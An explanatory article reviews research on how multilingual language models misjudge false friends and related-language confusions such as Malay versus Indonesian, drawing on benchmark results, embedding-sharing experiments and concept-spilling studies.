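GPT-4o scored 35.6% on false friends, which is close to chance, but it can't have been guessing, because it would then also have got only a third of the true cognates right. It usually answered "both", and it probably recognised most of the false friends it got right.

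GPT-5.4 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on false friends but 6 points lower on true cognates. The drop suggests that GPT-5.4 is slightly more likely to reject a sentence, which would raise its false-friend score even if it knew no more words than GPT-4o. But rejecting one of the two sentences at random in an extra 6% of questions would add only about 3 points. The margin of error is about 5 points even if each false friend counts only once, so most of the improvement looks real.

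Llama-3.3-70B's results fit a habit of accepting everything, the same habit that may have affected the StingrayBench results. DeepSeek-v4-pro had the opposite habit, rarely accepting both sentences. A model that never answered "both" and picked one of the two sentences at random would get 0% on true cognates and 50% on false friends, which is not far from DeepSeek's result. DeepSeek's false-friend score is almost equal to Qwen3.6-Plus's, but it is much weaker evidence that the model knows the words.

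Liang and colleagues also shuffled the answer options to guard against models that tended to pick one letter, as at least one did. The overall scores of DictaLM-2.0, a model built for Hebrew, match those of a program that always gives the same letter.

The effect of model size varied by model family. The Qwen2.5 models generally improved with size, with a large gain between 14 and 32 billion parameters. The Qwen3 models did best at 8 billion and dropped sharply at 14 billion, and the Aya-23 models changed little. These comparisons use overall accuracy, which is a poor guide to performance on false friends because "both" is the right answer to 1,494 of the 2,222 questions. A model that always answered "both" would get 67%. The 8-billion Qwen3 model got 60.0% overall but only 6.3% on false friends.

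Gemma-4-31B, whose mistakes on false friends were mostly answers of "both", did about equally well in the two languages. It got 223 of 364 questions right when only the Hebrew sentence made sense, and about 200 of 364 when only the Arabic one did. When Liang and colleagues added marks for the short vowels, which both languages normally leave out, the Hebrew score rose to 315. But the model also wrongly chose the Hebrew sentence in 204 more of the questions where only the Arabic one made sense. When they converted the text to Latin letters, it tended to choose the Arabic sentence instead.

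Adding the vowel marks lowered GPT-5.4's overall accuracy by 46 points, even though the marks should make a word easier to identify. The automatic tools that added them may have made mistakes, but the size of the drop suggests that the models depend heavily on words' usual spelling.

Some of the remaining errors may come from the test itself. Only one annotator reviewed the sentences, and some false friends have close meanings. Arabic *kharif* is "autumn" and Hebrew *horef* is "winter", and many sentences about one would also make sense about the other, so "both" is a fair answer for those. Liang and colleagues also capped replies at 20 tokens wherever they could, which leaves no room for a model to reason in writing before it answers. The scores may therefore understate what the models can do.

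### Does a sentence help?

Recognising a pair of false friends is different from spotting one in a sentence. SemCog Bench also tests models on labelling word pairs without any sentences. GPT-4o labelled 71.4% of the false friends correctly, twice its score on the sentence question, but GPT-5.4 labelled 47.0% correctly, which was lower than its score on the sentence question.

Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty had found a similar disconnect in *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*. They tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (BLOOMZ, Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1) on English words paired with Spanish, French or German words.

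In the first of three tasks, the models had to output "True" if two words meant the same and "False" if not. Guessing gets half of these right. Mistral, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each got at least 94% of the true cognates right, but only 37%, 25% and 29% of the false friends, respectively. Llama 2 got 55% of the false friends right. BLOOMZ got 90%, but only because it answered "False" to almost everything, including most true cognates.

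Scores depended mostly on whether the two words were spelled identically. Apart from BLOOMZ, every model got 100% of the identically spelled true cognates right and at most 9% of the identically spelled false friends. A program that only checked whether the spellings matched would get almost exactly these scores. When the spellings differed slightly, as in English *blank* and Spanish *blanco* ("target"), scores on false friends ranged from 24% to 85%. This fits the idea that the strict spelling rule for Indonesian–Malay made that part of StingrayBench harder, although this task gave the models no sentence for context.

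In the second task, models chose between two definitions for a word. For a false friend, the wrong definition was the word's meaning in the other language. Models did about as well on false friends as on true cognates, but not well on either. Even the best, Llama 3.1, averaged only 65%. The format may have been a problem. Llama 2 chose the right definition for only 20% of English words, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and poor knowledge of English is very unlikely to explain that.

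In the third task, Tanwar and colleagues put the words into sentences and tested only Llama 3.1, because people had to read its replies. They replaced a word with its false friend from the other language and asked what the marked word meant. In "She bought a colorful 'balón' for her child", for example, the context suggests a balloon, but Spanish *balón* means a ball. When the sentence was in English, the model gave the meaning that suited the context 70% of the time. For English words in Spanish, French or German sentences, it did so only 34% of the time and usually gave the English meaning.

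Tanwar and colleagues count it as a success when a model reads *balón* as "balloon". On StingrayBench, the model would fail if it then accepted the sentence. Llama 3.1 accepted 92% of the sentences it had reinterpreted this way. Working out the intended word helps someone who mixes up two languages while chatting, but someone who wants their writing corrected needs the model to detect the mistake.

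### Why would shared spelling mislead a model?

A language model splits text into tokens and stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Most multilingual models use a single vocabulary for all their languages, so a token has the same embedding in every language. The rest of the network then has to use the context to determine which meaning applies.

Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, tested the effect of this sharing. They trained small models on Dutch and English text, three-quarters of it Dutch. In some models, false friends such as *brand*, which is Dutch for "fire", had one embedding for both languages. In others they had one for each language. The researchers then measured how well each model could predict false friends in normal Dutch sentences, compared with ordinary Dutch words of similar length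 and frequency in the same position. Their measure was surprisal:

$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{context})$$

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a more predictable word has less.

False friends with a shared embedding had lower surprisal than ordinary words, although one might expect a second meaning to make a word harder to predict. When they had separate embeddings, there was no significant difference. Bilingual people tend to read false friends more slowly than other words or at the same speed, so the models with shared embeddings did not behave like bilingual readers.

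Frequency seems to explain the result. A model trained on *brand* in both languages gets more practice at predicting it, whatever it means. The shared embedding also made the model's internal representations of the Dutch and English words more alike. This could help explain why models accept a false friend in the wrong language, because a familiar string of letters may be treated as less out of place than it should be. The experiment doesn't test that directly, since all its sentences were correct.

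Separate embeddings for each language are a possible remedy with a large drawback. In *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025), Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues trained 24 small models, four for each of six pairs of English and another language. In each set of four, one model shared all the tokens that occurred in both languages, one shared only the half with the most similar meanings, one shared only the half with the least similar meanings, and one shared none. The researchers then taught each model in English to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on that task in the second language.

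When the languages shared no tokens, almost nothing the models learned carried over from one language to the other. The English–Arabic model scored 33% in Arabic, no better than guessing. Sharing the tokens with dissimilar meanings raised this to 49%, and sharing those with similar meanings raised it to 61%. In Spanish, sharing either half of the tokens raised the score from 43% to about 74%. Any overlap helped in all six language pairs.

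Kallini and colleagues also found that in the four pairs of more distant languages, such as English and Turkish, sharing only the dissimilar tokens had the side effect of pulling their unrelated meanings together inside the model. The effect was weaker in English–Spanish and English–German, perhaps because the surrounding words did more to help the model keep the meanings apart.

Shared tokens therefore help a model use in one language what it learned in another, but they probably make false friends harder for it. For most purposes, the benefit outweighs the harm. But neither study asked a model what a false friend means, and both used models hundreds of times smaller than Llama-3.3-70B.

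### What happens when a model writes?

In StingrayBench, models judge sentences that people wrote. When a model writes text itself, it can avoid unfamiliar words, but it can also misuse words that weren't in the prompt.

In *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026) looked for meanings that leak from one language into another. One of their examples is a French sentence in which someone uses a *cravate*, a necktie, to pull a horse's saddle. English *tie* can mean a necktie or something to fasten with, but *cravate* can't mean something to fasten with. The two words don't look alike, so they aren't false friends, but the mistake is similar.

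The researchers took the 100 English words with the most senses in WordNet and had GPT-4o translate them into nine languages, from French and German to Hindi and Japanese. They then asked 16 models, in each language, for exactly five meanings of each translated word, with three example sentences per meaning. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the meanings with dictionary entries. On average, it rejected 20% of the meanings from Apertus-70B, the lowest rate, and 41% of those from Llama 3.1 8B, the highest. Apertus comes from the same two Swiss universities as the study.

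These figures don't measure error rates in ordinary writing. A model asked for five meanings of a word that has only three must invent two, so 40% of its answers will be wrong even if it gives all three real meanings. Badanin and colleagues acknowledge this and use the figures to compare models under the same pressure.

The judging adds more uncertainty. Gemini agreed with native speakers on 77% of the meanings, so small differences between models mean little. Three other judge models ranked the 16 models almost identically, so the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of judge, though all four could share the same mistakes. The average rate for Spanish was also strangely high, at about 41%, twice that of Portuguese or Italian, although there is plenty of Spanish text to learn from. Badanin and colleagues mention that the Spanish dictionary may be incomplete, which seems a more likely cause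 than the models knowing Spanish so poorly.

To find out whether the wrong meanings came from English, the researchers checked the meanings that the judge had rejected for Llama models against an English dictionary. About 70% were valid English meanings. This supports English as a source, but it needs a comparison, because the English words were the ones with the most senses, and a meaning that a model made up would also have had a fair chance of matching one of those senses.

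### Translation and smaller languages

These studies measured wrong answers to test questions and dictionary mismatches, and none measured harm to users. Badanin and colleagues warn that models could misread what users want, which they say would be serious in legal translation and medical information. The concern is reasonable, but they didn't count such cases or test translations of real documents.

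The tests suggest that machine translations could contain mistakes that are easy to miss. A Malay translation that uses *polisi* for the police will look normal to anyone who reads it as Indonesian, but not to a Malay reader. A native speaker of the target language is therefore a better checker than someone who knows only the larger related language. Asking a second model to check may not help much, since even GPT-5.4 failed to pick out the faulty sentence in 42% of the false-friend questions.

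Models may also accept faulty text more often in some languages than in others. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters accepted 88% of true factual statements in Korean but rejected fewer than 30% of false ones. In English, it rejected at least two-thirds of the false statements.

Some newer evidence bears on the confusion of Malay with Indonesian that Nomoto reported in 2023. AI safety institutes and government bodies from several countries tested two open models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that the models mixed up two of the languages, Malay and Cantonese, with similar ones. Vij and colleagues don't say how often this happened, so the result can't be compared with Nomoto's.

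In the same exercise, an English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, "copy", which sounds harmless. Vij and colleagues note that this affected the response. The translation caused that problem, but a model that confused two related words could change the meaning of a request in the same way.

Saw Shier Nee, an AI lecturer at the University of Malaya, told Malaysia's national news agency, Bernama, that most of the Malay data in these models is based on Indonesian, though this is an expert's explanation rather than a measurement.

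Vij and colleagues suggest ending Malay prompts with *Sila jawab dalam Bahasa Melayu*, "Please respond in Malay". They propose it for future tests and haven't reported whether it works, but users can easily try it. It may keep the reply in Malay overall, but an occasional word that looks Malay may still be used with its Indonesian meaning.
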